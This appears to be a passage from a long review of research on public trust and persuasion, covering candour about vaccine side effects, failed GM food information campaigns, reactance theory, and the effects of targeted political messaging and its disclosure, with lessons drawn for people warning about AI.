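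Petersen argues that the reluctance bad news creates is "reason-based". People who hold back because of a stated side effect have a specific concern, which a doctor can answer by explaining how rare the effect is. People who suspect a cover-up are harder to reach, since they may see the doctor as part of it. Some of the lost acceptance may also be justified, because a serious side effect makes a vaccine worse and gives people who learn of it some reason to want it less.

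The experiments give less support to Petersen's further claim that openness "ensures long-term trust", because they measured what people thought after reading one message, and nobody followed the participants into the next health crisis.

### Who trusts a balanced message

In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues studied who responds to candour. They compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that followed five published rules: inform rather than persuade, give both benefits and harms without false balance, disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and answer common misconceptions in advance.

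The first experiment, in April 2021, involved 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read a persuasive text from the National Health Service website, which urged people to get vaccinated, called the vaccines safe and effective, and listed minor side effects without saying how often they occur. Another group read a balanced text, which treated vaccination as the reader's own choice and gave figures for the vaccines' effectiveness and the frequency of side effects. A third group read a lightly edited version of the persuasive text. Readers rated the trustworthiness of the original persuasive text at 5.28 out of 7 and the balanced text at 5.39, a difference that chance could explain.

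In the second experiment, 1,034 British adults read about building a new nuclear power station, and the persuasive text was drawn from government policy documents. This time readers trusted the balanced version more (4.92 versus 4.70) and also thought better of whoever wrote it.

Readers' earlier opinions explain most of the difference. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a reader's opinion of the vaccines, or of nuclear power, lay above the average before reading. The estimates that Kerr and colleagues published imply that the balanced text's advantage in trust, also in standard deviations, was roughly

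vaccines: 0.05 − 0.13z

nuclear power: 0.22 − 0.24z

Among readers whose prior support was one standard deviation below average, the text that admitted bad news had a trust advantage of 0.18 on vaccines and 0.46 on nuclear power. Such readers were close to neutral in the vaccine experiment but clearly opposed in the nuclear one. Among readers one standard deviation above average, the advantage disappeared or turned slightly negative. Most people in the vaccine experiment already thought well of the vaccines, so the average did not show the gain among doubters. Only the most enthusiastic 14% found the persuasive vaccine text slightly more trustworthy, and they trusted both texts a great deal.

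Doubters also made fewer mental counterarguments when they read the balanced texts, and they felt less anger when the topic was vaccines. Counterarguing and anger are the two components of reactance, the resistance that some researchers feared climate messages would provoke. Candour seems to work best with doubters, the people campaigners find hardest to approach.

But it did not always persuade them. People who read the persuasive nuclear text supported the power station more than those who read the balanced one, even though they trusted the text less. This held whatever they had thought beforehand. As in the Danish and American experiments, trust and persuasion moved in opposite directions. Kerr and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it.

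The two vaccine texts left people equally willing to get vaccinated. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* reports two experiments by University of Cambridge researchers in which detailed figures on effectiveness and side effects neither raised nor lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*. When the advantages of an action far outweigh its disadvantages, informing people has much the same effect as persuading them, because the full facts are persuasive. The more closely balanced the advantages and disadvantages, the more persuasive power a speaker loses by presenting both.

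In their experiments, Kerr and colleagues did not tell readers who had written the texts, so the results may not apply to a speaker with a reputation. They also tested only messages in favour of something, whereas a warning about AI argues against something, and its inconvenient facts are the reassuring ones. They did not test a text that gives all the facts on both sides and then openly recommends a course of action, which is what an honest campaigner would probably want to write.

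### When admitting doubt costs trust

A speaker can also lose trust by admitting too much doubt. In 2025 the CDC stopped telling the public plainly that vaccines had no link to autism and began stressing that a link could not be ruled out. Robert Böhm and colleagues tested both versions on nearly 3,000 Americans in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026). People who read the new wording saw vaccines as riskier and were less willing to have them, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). They also trusted the agency less and were more willing to accept conspiracy theories. The effect was similar across political parties, CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports.

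This seems to contradict what Petersen and colleagues found, since here an agency admitted something unfavourable to vaccines and lost trust. The difference probably lies in what it admitted. People can weigh a named side effect with a known frequency, but "cannot be ruled out" applies to nearly anything and implies more doubt than the research on autism supports. The CDC's new wording is as vague as some reassurances, but it alarms people instead of calming them. Böhm's co-author Lau Lilleholt Harpviken told the University of Copenhagen that such wording can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". The researchers accept openness about uncertainty, but want agencies to state it in proportion to everything else they know.

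The CDC's new text was a kind of warning. It raised people's sense of risk, as warnings are meant to, but it also reduced their trust in the agency. People warning about AI can't assume that a frightened audience also believes they are honest.

### What hesitant people say put them off

Experiments like these use short texts and ask for an immediate reaction. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues, 2024) instead examines responses to real messages over a whole pandemic. It reports a survey, run from December 2022 to February 2023, of 763 Germans who had been hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 34.7% said politicians' and scientists' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, 11.8% said it had made them more open-minded, and the rest reported no change.

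Of those who had become more sceptical, 91% said the communication was incomprehensible, compared with 26% of those who had become more open-minded. The reason they most often ranked first was that officials' claims had not matched the reality of the pandemic, followed closely by the gap between the advertised 90% effectiveness and the number of vaccinated people they saw falling ill. Among all respondents who thought information had been missing, 42% ranked detailed figures on side effects first.

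An accurate figure such as "90% effective" can later seem like a broken promise. Suppose that over some period 10 in every 1,000 unvaccinated people fall ill, compared with 1 in every 1,000 vaccinated people. The vaccine has cut the risk by 90% in relative terms and spared 9 people in every 1,000 in absolute terms. Someone who hears only "90% effective" may take it as a promise about their own chances of staying well. When a new variant such as Omicron arrives and many vaccinated people fall ill, that person may conclude that officials lied, even if the figure was accurate for the earlier strain.

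Wegwarth and colleagues also describe an official who adjusted the number itself. Anthony Fauci, then the US president's chief medical adviser, first said that 60 to 70% of people had to be vaccinated for herd immunity, and later raised the figure in steps to 85%. By their account, he explained that the early figures had reflected what he thought the public would accept. He had changed the claim, and by admitting it he gave listeners a reason to question his other figures.

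A survey like this one can't show that poor communication made people sceptical, because it has no control group of similar people who heard something clearer, and it relies on people's memory of how their minds changed. Someone who turned against vaccines because of a friend or a political party may sincerely blame the government's messages afterwards. The respondents also chose from lists of reasons that the researchers had written. And because the survey covered only hesitant people, it missed everyone whom the same messages had convinced early on, so the sample would contain mostly annoyed people even if vague messages had reassured ten people for every one they annoyed.

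One result even counts against the case for candour. Wegwarth and colleagues asked respondents which of four descriptions of the vaccine they trusted most. The one that gave benefits and harms in absolute numbers was the choice of 28.3%, and 29.0% chose the one that gave only the 90% figure. Hesitant people said they wanted numbers on side effects, but they did not clearly prefer the message that supplied them. The description that gave benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones, which makes a vaccine look best, did worst at 19.1%, though its distance from the top was modest.

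### One message for everyone

Even if candour works best on doubters, the evidence from vaccines offers campaigners little reason to give doubters the full facts and supporters a short slogan. Green, Druckman and colleagues (2022), in *Using General Messages to Persuade on a Politicized Scientific Issue*, ran an experiment with 24,682 Americans in the weeks after regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccine. They classed participants who called themselves "extremely unlikely" to take it as resistant. Participants saw either no message or one of five: their own doctor's recommendation, most scientists' recommendation, a request to imagine that most people they knew had taken the vaccine, an appeal to patriotism, or an appeal to preventing harm.

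Among people who read no message, 22% were resistant to the vaccine. The share fell to 17% among those who read that their doctor recommended it and to 19% among those who read about preventing harm. Only the patriotic message had no effect distinguishable from chance.

Green and colleagues then used a machine-learning method to search for subgroups that had reacted differently to the messages. The method repeatedly splits the sample where a message's effect changes. It uses some people to find the subgroups and others to measure the effects, which guards against mistaking noise for a pattern. For every message, fewer than 5% of people had an estimated reaction clearly above or below the average. Neither party nor ideology systematically changed the effect of the patriotic or harm messages, which is further evidence against moral reframing by party. There were almost no signs of backfire,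 with 0.1% of people predicted to become more resistant after the patriotic message and none after the others.

SPS's *Effects of different types of written vaccination information on COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* reports that in a large British trial, strongly hesitant people, about 10% of the population, responded better to information about their own benefit than to information about the benefit to everyone. This does not contradict the American result, because the harm message there combined protecting oneself with protecting others. It suggests that tailoring may still help if it tells strongly hesitant people what the vaccine will do for them. A campaigner could put that benefit first in a message for everybody, since it applies to the willing too.

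If a general message moves everyone by the same amount, the gap between Republicans and Democrats stays as wide as before, and the most resistant people remain the most resistant. Green and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and think targeted messages still have a role because of it. Their experiment did not measure trust or test its messages against a rival message. It does show that a speaker who tells everyone the same thing may lose very little persuasive power. That speaker also never has to explain why different audiences heard different things.

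### Trading persuasion now for trust later

So candour is sometimes free and sometimes costs a speaker support. When it does cost something, the speaker has to judge whether the trust is worth it. Suppose candour would lose C supporters today. If the speaker hides the bad news, the audience will find out with probability q, and the speaker will then lose L supporters over all later messages. On those terms candour pays when

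C < qL, which means q > C / L

A hypothetical health agency has 10,000 readers, and mentioning a side effect would put off 300 of them. If readers later discover that the agency hid it, 500 fewer will follow its advice on each of the next four vaccines, a total loss (L) of 2,000. The agency should admit the side effect if the chance of discovery is above 300 / 2,000, or 15%. Discovery is close to certain for a side effect that will show up in millions of patients.

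The calculation leaves out any trust that candour earns directly, and it counts dishonesty as harmful only if it is discovered. But it does show that the case for candour is strongest for speakers who will address the same people for years, because their L is large. L is almost zero for a speaker who must get a crowd out of a burning building.

Oxman and colleagues reach similar conclusions on ethical grounds. They say health authorities are more justified in persuading people when the evidence is firm, when the danger is great, and when one person's choice affects others, as with an infectious disease. An emergency can therefore justify an urgent message. But they consider it manipulation to withhold a well-documented, serious side effect, even if the benefits far outweigh it. By their standard, people warning about AI catastrophe could cite a great danger to everyone, but would have to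 concede that the evidence for it is uncertain.

The loss may also fall on people who did nothing wrong. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026) reports a poll in which 50% of Americans trusted the CDC. Trust in state health agencies fell from 80% to 66% in a year, and trust in local ones from 82% to 70%, although neither runs the CDC. The poll can't establish why trust fell. Still, if people who lose faith in one agency start to doubt others, a speaker who counts only their own losses will underestimate L.

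There is little evidence that the trust a speaker earns through candor lasts. De Maria, Branda and colleagues (2026), in *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust*, reviewed research from 2015 to 2026 and concluded that trust in institutions is among the strongest predictors of whether people accept vaccines, often stronger than what they know, and that information alone doesn't work once trust has gone. This supports the view that trust is worth having, but it doesn't show that one honest leaflet builds lasting trust. The closest experimental evidence comes from Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), who found in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* that when conflicting news followed a government announcement, people lost more trust if the announcement had been confident than if it had acknowledged uncertainty.

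None of the experiments described here settles whether vaccine messages earn more trust when they admit bad news. To do that, researchers would have to give some people the bad news and others a vague reassurance, let both groups learn the truth as they ordinarily would, and return months later with advice from the same agency about a different vaccine.

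## Why did information campaigns fail to win trust in genetically modified food?

The long European dispute over genetically modified (GM) food suggests that people often judge speakers simply by whether the speakers agree with them. Health officials who admit a vaccine's side effects hope to be judged by their candour instead. GM foods come from plants, animals or microbes whose genes scientists have altered directly. In the 1990s, many of the people who developed, sold and regulated these foods believed that Europeans would accept them once they understood them. But when researchers tested the explanations on shoppers, the shoppers became slightly less likely to choose GM food.

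### How Europe turned against GM food

The first labelled product was a purée made from genetically modified tomatoes, which the British supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway launched in February 1996 after giving leaflets and samples to opinion leaders. Scholderer (2004) recounts in *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe* that the public stayed calm and the purée gained market share quickly, then lost it once the promotion stopped. That November, American soybeans reached European harbours with a GM variety from Monsanto mixed in, and nobody had told the buyers. Campaign groups publicised the discovery when the "mad cow" scandal in Britain had already made people anxious about food safety.

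A 1997 EU law required labels on GM food. In September 1998 Nestlé tested the German public's reaction with a labelled chocolate bar, and Greenpeace picketed the supermarkets that sold it. Within the week most European retail chains had declared that they would not sell GM food until it was shown to be safe. In June 1999 five governments, including Denmark's and Italy's, called for a halt to new approvals, and the EU granted none until May 2004.

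The industry had planned to explain the technology to the public. In autumn 1997 Scholderer's team brought together 48 European experts on food biotechnology, from companies, regulators, consumer groups and environmental organisations. Most favoured giving people facts. They reasoned that people knew too little about the technology to be sure of its risks and benefits, and so rejected it as a precaution. They expected better-informed people to weigh the risks against the benefits and accept the technology. Researchers call this the "deficit model", as the review *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* explains. According to Durant and Legge (2005), multinational companies and the US government made the same assumption when they promoted GM food around the world.

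According to Scholderer, events in Europe moved so fast that nobody put the experts' strategies into practice before the freeze. The evidence on whether they would have worked comes mostly from experiments.

### The shopping-mall experiment

In June and July 1999, as the freeze began, interviewers recruited 1,405 shoppers in malls in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the UK. Each shopper looked at four beers or four yoghurts, without tasting them, and one of the four was labelled as genetically modified. The modified beer was cheap and took less energy to brew. The modified yoghurt was fat-free and smooth without additives.

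Most of the shoppers also read one of two texts. A four-page glossy brochure described the technology, gave the arguments for and against it, and said what its supporters and opponents stood to gain. A one-page sheet described only the modified beer or yoghurt and its advantages. The researchers attributed each copy to the European Commission, a "European Association of Consumers" or a "European Association of Industry". They had invented both associations, and told the shoppers so afterwards. A control group of about 200 people saw the labelled products but read neither text. Everyone then ranked the four products and answered questions about GM food, and those who had read a text also rated its supposed source.

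Neither text changed what people thought of GM food. In a first report in 2000, Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues wrote that information did not increase acceptance and that "the reverse was found to be true". Scholderer and Frewer gave the figures in *The biotechnology communication paradox* (2003), which covered 1,650 people, including shoppers in Denmark and Germany who had seen advertisements for the same products. In the control group, 20.3% ranked the GM product first, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The share was between 13% and 15% for each of the materials that other participants read or saw.

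Scholderer and Frewer argue that the materials failed because they reminded people of opinions they already had. A shopper comparing yoghurts may be thinking about fat and texture, but after reading a page about gene technology, the shopper remembers disapproving of it and chooses accordingly. Grunert adds in *Consumer acceptance of genetically modified food products in Europe* that the label alone did not have this effect.

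The fall of about six percentage points is less certain than it looks, because the control group was small. A rough margin of error runs from under one point to about twelve. The failure to raise acceptance is more certain. Interviewers had turned away anyone who gave the most hostile answer to all three opening questions, and acceptance still didn't rise among the more persuadable people who remained. Scholderer found the same failure in all six published attempts to change attitudes to GM food. In one of them, a German study by Peters, people thought of more objections when the newspaper article or television report they saw was more favourable to the technology.

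After seeing advertisements and product sheets promoting the GM product, people were less likely to choose it, but their stated opinions did not change. A survey of attitudes alone would have shown only that the campaign had not persuaded people, and would have missed that it had backfired.

### A puzzle about honesty

Frewer and colleagues reported one way in which the source seemed to matter. People were more likely to choose the GM product if they got the product sheet from a source they thought honest, or the balanced brochure from a source they thought dishonest.

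The product sheet is close to a recommendation, so its effect depends on how much readers trust its source. A distrusted source might benefit from the brochure because readers don't expect an interested party to print its opponents' arguments. A trusted source doesn't benefit from that surprise, and readers may take the arguments against GM food more seriously when a body they trust repeats them. On this reading, a speaker should present both sides if it has a poor reputation, but can simply make its case if it has a good one.

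But the researchers randomly assigned only the sources, not people's opinions of the sources' honesty. People who already liked GM food may have chosen the GM product, thought well of whoever had praised it, and thought badly of whoever had given space to its critics. That would produce the same pattern even if perceived honesty had no effect on anyone's choice. The advice to distrusted speakers is plausible, but it needs its own experiment.

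Industry was the least trusted source in Denmark, Italy and the UK. Germans trusted it as much as the other two.

### Does trust come before the attitude or after it?

Many researchers in the 1990s thought that people's attitudes to a new technology depended mainly on whether they trusted the institutions that promoted and regulated it, because few people can judge gene technology for themselves. If that is right, a campaigner should find a trusted messenger. Other researchers thought that trust depended on attitudes, so people who dislike GM food would conclude that someone who praises it is biased or has been bought. In that case, a trusted messenger who delivers an unwelcome message will lose trust without changing the audience's opinion.

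Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, used the shopping-mall data to compare the two views. Their statistical model separated the direct effect of a text on attitudes from any effect that worked through trust. The route through trust has two links, and its strength is their product:

effect through trust = (effect of the source on trust) × (effect of trust on attitude)

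Frewer and colleagues concluded that perceptions of the source contributed very little to attitude change, and that people's attitudes to GM food were driving their trust in the source. Choosing a different messenger can raise approval through trust only if the messenger affects trust and trust affects approval. For example, if naming a consumer group instead of an industry body raised trust by half a point on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of trust raised approval of GM food by 0.4, approval would rise by 0.2 points.

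In a further analysis, Scholderer found that people's prior attitudes to GM food explained 7% of the variation in how expert they judged the source to be, and 10% of the variation in how trustworthy they judged it. The source named on the text explained 4% and 6%. The figures for individual countries are mostly lower than these averages, and the pattern is less consistent. In Italy the named source mattered slightly more than prior attitudes for judgements of expertise, and in Germany it mattered slightly more for trustworthiness. Still, it is surprising that shoppers' prior opinions of GM food mattered as much as whether the text came from an industry lobby, a consumer group or the European Commission.

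Scholderer also warned that a trusted body such as a consumer organisation might lose all its credibility by endorsing GM food. The data do not establish that, because the researchers asked about trust only once, after people had read the text, and the control group did not rate any source. The experiment shows that opponents of GM food trusted its advocates less than supporters did, but not how the same shoppers would have rated those advocates if they had kept quiet. Two of the three sources also had no reputation to lose. Shoppers who had never heard of the "European Association of Consumers" could judge it by little except whether they liked what it said.

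The evidence against the first view has a gap too. Attitudes barely changed in this experiment, so there was almost no change for trust to explain. People had also formed their opinions of GM food over several years, during which the unlabelled soybeans gave them a reason to distrust the companies involved. That distrust may have helped create the attitudes that later shaped whom they believed in the experiment. If so, a poll finding that people both fear a technology and distrust those who speak about it, as with AI companies' warnings, can't show which came first.

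### People who saw no point in the food

The experts may also have addressed the risks of GM food when people wanted to know why it was needed. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) argue in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* that promoters took the benefits for granted and assumed that people who rejected GM food must be misjudging the risks. People in discussion groups in ten countries asked why anyone would modify food when the shops were already full of it.

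Gaskell and colleagues then examined a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries. Some 62% saw risks in GM food and no benefits, and 83% of that group opposed it. Another 18% saw both risks and benefits, and just over half of them supported it. Of the 14% who saw benefits and no risks, 81% supported it. The other 6% saw neither. So a campaign that removed every fear would still have left about two-thirds of the public seeing no benefit in the food. This was a single survey, and people who disliked GM food for other reasons may have denied its benefits as a result. But many people evidently tolerate a risk when they also see a benefit.

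The shopping-mall texts described only minor benefits, such as a smoother fat-free yoghurt. Scholderer's third study let people taste a product instead. In 2000 he and his collaborators had 746 people in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden taste eight cheeses, then taste their favourite again three weeks later. Some heard that it contained a genetically modified culture, some heard that it also had a third of the usual fat, and some heard nothing. None of the cheese was modified. Scholderer reports that tasting appeared to make attitudes more favourable, which written information had never done. People who heard about the lower fat also relied less on their general views of nature and technology when judging GM food. Those who heard only about the modification relied on those views more, perhaps because they felt cheated.

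### Telling people that scientists agree

Consensus messages tell people what most scientists believe, so people don't have to weigh the evidence themselves. These messages have had some success with climate change, and researchers have also tried them on GM crops, which most scientists consider as safe as conventional ones.

Suldovsky and Akin (2023), in *The Role of Trust in Communicating Scientific Consensus and the Environmental Benefits*, found that a message about the scientific consensus on genetically modified crops lowered how risky people thought the crops were for the environment. Adding information about benefits also lowered perceived risk and made people expect greater benefits from the crops. But the consensus message backfired among people with low trust in industry scientists.

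That result makes sense if those people hear "scientists agree" as "scientists paid by the industry agree". They may even take the message as evidence of the industry's influence. This is a guess about their reasoning, and distrustful people differ from others in many ways besides distrust. The average effect was still favourable, as it was in Kerr and Wilson (2018). *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* tested consensus messages on climate change and GM food safety with psychology students. Both messages raised the students' estimates of how far scientists agree, which in turn raised their own agreement.

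A speaker who plans to cite experts has good reason to say who they are and who pays them. Disclosure might not win over distrustful listeners, but without it they may make their own assumptions.

### Does openness about research help?

Companies suspected of hiding bad results could promise to be open. Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues (2018), in *Open and transparent research practices and public perceptions of the trustworthiness*, tested such promises on 1,097 Americans. Most participants read a press release about a new, more nutritious soybean from Monsanto, an invented company called Virens or an invented university department. Some versions contained vague pledges, such as "making wise decisions". Others, from Virens or the university, said that the organisation now announced its studies in advance, published its data and explained its methods.

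Openness raised the organisation's credibility by the equivalent of roughly five points on a 100-point scale, and being a university instead of a company raised it by about seven. Readers of the open version were also less sceptical of the researchers, but did not rate them as more competent or more benevolent.

Existing attitudes to GM food accounted for about 27% of the variation in the organisation's credibility, while openness accounted for less than 1%. Openness would probably have even less effect on a real audience, because Landrum and colleagues excluded 94 people who had read about the open practices but failed to notice them. These were about a quarter of those who had read the open versions.

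One reason for the weak effect is that 48% of participants thought scientists already had to publish their data, so the promise to publish may have sounded like ordinary practice. The promise was also only a favourable claim by a company about itself, whereas an agency that names a vaccine's side effect admits something against its own interest. People who said they had heard more about GM food were more sceptical of the researchers, which is the reverse of what the deficit model predicts.

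### When information did change minds

Some evidence supports the deficit model. A later experiment with 3,000 people in Germany and the United States, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, tested scientific messages about climate change and GM food. The messages moved people's policy preferences towards prevailing scientific opinion, mainly among people who had disagreed with it. Those who already agreed hardly moved, except on climate in the United States. Trust in the source generally made no difference, and trust in scientists mattered only for GM food in the United States.

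In experimental auctions in 2003, participants in three American states, Britain and France often thought better of GM food after learning about benefits to health, the environment or the world's food supply, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*. But those who started out opposed were less willing to accept the information, whereas in the later experiment the opponents were the ones who changed their views.

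The most likely explanation is that some people held their opinions more firmly than others. The researchers suggest that participants in the German and American experiment had weak attitudes, though they did not measure this. Someone who is vaguely uneasy about GM food can easily change their mind on learning that scientists consider it safe. The shoppers of 1999, however, had lived through several years of scares and protests. Scholderer found that European consumers' opinions of GM food were tied to their broader views on nature, technology and who holds power over the food supply, so changing those opinions with one brochure would have been hard. Frewer and colleagues cautioned in 2000 that their results probably applied only where attitudes to GM food were already well established.

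The experiments also measured different responses. Telling a researcher that regulators should allow GM crops is easier than choosing the modified yoghurt for oneself. The shopping-mall study also had only about 50 people for each combination of text and source in each country, too few to detect the modest shifts that an experiment with 3,000 people can.

Anyone warning about AI would therefore do well to find out how settled an audience's opinions are before deciding how much to explain. A plain account of the evidence may be enough for people who have hardly thought about the subject, but for those who have already taken sides, it may mostly remind them which side they are on.

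## What happens when people notice that a message was aimed at them?

Shoppers in the GM food experiments often judged a speaker by whether they agreed with the message. When a message is tailored, people may also judge the speaker for choosing words to suit them, if they notice. Most experiments on this have used political advertising, and labels about targeting changed little in them, partly because many people didn't notice the labels. Voters reacted much more strongly when they saw a promise meant for a different group. None of the experiments tested how people react when they learn that a speaker has been telling several groups different things, which is the bigger danger for someone who tailors warnings about AI.

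### Feeling pressured and feeling tricked

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes it as a chain of causes. People believe they are free to choose, for example, whether to own a car. Someone then threatens that freedom, which can happen just by trying to persuade them. The threat provokes anger and objections, and people try to regain the freedom by dismissing the message, disliking the speaker or doing the opposite of what the speaker wants.

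The strength of the threat probably depends on what the speaker asks people to give up. In Switzerland, 81% of people said they would pay more for local and seasonal products, but only 40% were willing to give up their car. By the same logic, a campaigner who asks people to support limits on a few AI companies should provoke less reactance than one who asks them to stop using chatbots.

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) offered a different account, based on what people learn from a lifetime of dealing with salespeople and advertisers. Suppose a charity fundraiser phones a man and mentions that she grew up in his town. At first he takes this as a friendly coincidence. If he then recognises it as a technique, the remark means something different to him. He works out what she wants, considers whether the technique is fair, and adjusts his opinion of both her and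 the charity. He may decide that fundraisers need some way to start a conversation, and donate anyway. In this model both sides have their own aims, so people can recognise a tactic without rejecting the person who uses it.

People who notice that a message was aimed at them tend to hold it against the speaker. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a review that pooled earlier research, reports that in most studies people who recognised a marketer's tactics judged the marketer's actions less favourably, though the results varied considerably.

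Under the two theories, a message that fits a listener's views should cause less reactance than a generic one because it puts little pressure on them, but it also gives them more reason for suspicion if they notice the fit. A blunt warning may annoy people without making them doubt the speaker's honesty. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats threats to freedom, concern about deception and reluctance to change as separate motives for resisting. Surveys don't always separate the first two. The questionnaire in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* includes "The message tried to manipulate me" among its measures of a threat to freedom, so a high score could mean that people felt pressured or tricked.

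### How much targeting gains

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political targeting in 2022 and published the results in 2023. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements for either an immigration bill or universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to learn which advertisement worked best on which kind of person. They then recruited more than 5,000 new people. Some saw the advertisement that had worked best overall, some saw one picked at random, and others saw one that a machine-learning model had chosen for people like them. A control group received only basic facts about the policy.

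Targeting people on one characteristic, such as their party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement. Targeting on several characteristics at once, such as ideology, age and moral values, was no more effective than targeting on one. The gain is small when the original effect is small. If the best overall advertisement moves opinion by 2 points, the targeted one moves it by at most 3.4.

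The gain from targeting also varied substantially between the two policies, and Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, notes that targeting did no better than the best general message when Tappin and colleagues used advertisements that covered several issues. Tappin and colleagues tested which message worked on whom, instead of guessing from people's politics as moral reframing does. Few campaigns can afford to test dozens of messages on thousands of people first.

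Language models make it easy to write a separate message for every reader, but tailoring doesn't reliably make messages more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4 wrote messages using readers' political and demographic details. They persuaded people, but no more than the best message it wrote without those details. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, nearly every kind of AI persuasion changed attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but customised messages did not clearly beat a single generic one.

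By contrast, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had their personal details, the odds that they would change their opinion were 81.7% higher than when they debated a human. Without those details, GPT-4 lost much of this advantage. GPT-4 is now far behind the strongest models, which may be better at tailoring but may also write better general messages.

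Matching an advertisement's style to someone's personality seems to make it slightly more persuasive. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, or about one in 40. People counted as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale, which is easier to achieve than changing their minds.

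### Telling people that an advertisement is targeted

People tell pollsters they disapprove of targeted political advertising, so warning them that an advertisement is targeted might put them off it. Carrella and colleagues tested this with people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and interest in new ideas. They used a language model to judge which of 1,552 real political advertisements from Facebook would appeal to each group. Each participant rated five advertisements that didn't match their personality, five that did, and five that matched but carried a popup warning about targeting. In the second and third experiments, the popup described the advertisement as "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

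| Experiment | Participants | Not matched | Matched, with warning | Matched, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Second | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| Third | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The numbers are average ratings of persuasiveness out of 5. In the first two experiments the warning made almost no difference. In the third it removed about two-fifths of the advantage, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Carrella and colleagues consider the drop negligible because it was within 0.126 points of zero, which they treated as equivalent to no effect. That range is generous, since the entire advantage of matching was between 0.15 and 0.21 points. Most of the advantage remained after the warning, but the experiments can't show that all of it did.

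Carrella and colleagues had removed the advertisers' names, so their study also could not show whether a warning about targeting damages trust in the speaker. Participants knew that the match was based on their answers to earlier surveys, which may have seemed less intrusive than being tracked across the internet. Some may have taken the warning as a sign that the advertisement would suit them.

Gordon, Stafford and Dommett (2024), in *A Cue to Trust?*, measured trust in an invented British political party, the Reconnect Party. They showed its advertisements to 1,222 adults, half of whom also saw a bright yellow banner that named the sponsor and explained that the party had selected viewers by age, income and gender. Average trust in the party was 4.94 out of 7 both with and without the banner. Participants who agreed more with the party's message trusted it more, by 0.76 points for each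 extra point of agreement on a five-point scale. Those who saw the banner rated the advertisements slightly more manipulative (3.42 versus 3.33), but chance could explain the difference.

Only 44.5% of people who saw the banner recalled any information about targeting. So did 24% of the control group, who had seen no banner, which suggests that some of the correct answers were guesses. *Empty Transparency?*, by Jansen and Krämer, tested labels on 227 German Facebook users. Most of them did not recall the label either, and it had no statistically significant effect on how credible or trustworthy they found the source. But with about 76 people in each of three groups, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than nearly half a standard deviation.

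Disclosure can even help the advertiser. In *The Influence of Political Fit, Issue Fit, and Targeted Political Advertising Disclosures*, Hirsch, Binder and Matthes (2024) ran an experiment with 421 people. Disclosure made them more aware that the party had used their data, and that awareness led to a better opinion of the party. Disclosure also made them more likely to say they would hold back in future because others might be watching (a chilling effect). When the party suited people's politics, they were less likely to question whether the targeting was appropriate. Whether people feel manipulated therefore seems to depend partly on whether they already like the speaker.

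Lawmakers have proposed several versions of these labels. *Shielding citizens?* (Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues, 2023) compared them in an experiment with 1,331 people. Two versions, one from the EU's Digital Services Act and one from the US Honest Ads Act, made people more alert to persuasion. The chance that the labels made the advertisement less effective was slim.

Labels do more harm to commercial advertisers who disguise their advertising. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on sponsored content, which is paid promotion made to look like ordinary articles or posts. Disclosing the sponsorship lowered people's opinion of the brand and the source, and made them more resistant to persuasion. A likely reason is that the disclosure told readers something new, whereas anyone who sees a political advertisement already knows that the party wants their vote. A warning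 about AI in a sermon or a union meeting is more like sponsored content. If a congregation learned that a campaign group had drafted the sermon, its members might feel they had mistaken an advertisement for their pastor's own words.

### Hearing a promise meant for somebody else

Tailored messages often reach the wrong people. *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011) describes an experiment in a national survey of 2,500 Americans before the 2010 congressional elections. Respondents read about an invented candidate named Williams, who was a Democrat for some and a Republican for others. Williams promised to work hard for the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Respondents then rated how likely they were to vote for him, from 0 to 100.

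The promise to the middle class was in effect a message to everyone, since up to 86% of Americans place themselves somewhere in the middle class. Williams's average score was about 50 when he made that promise, whichever party he belonged to, and about 30 for most of the narrower promises. When he promised to work for religious conservatives, he scored 40.5 as a Republican and 23.4 as a Democrat.

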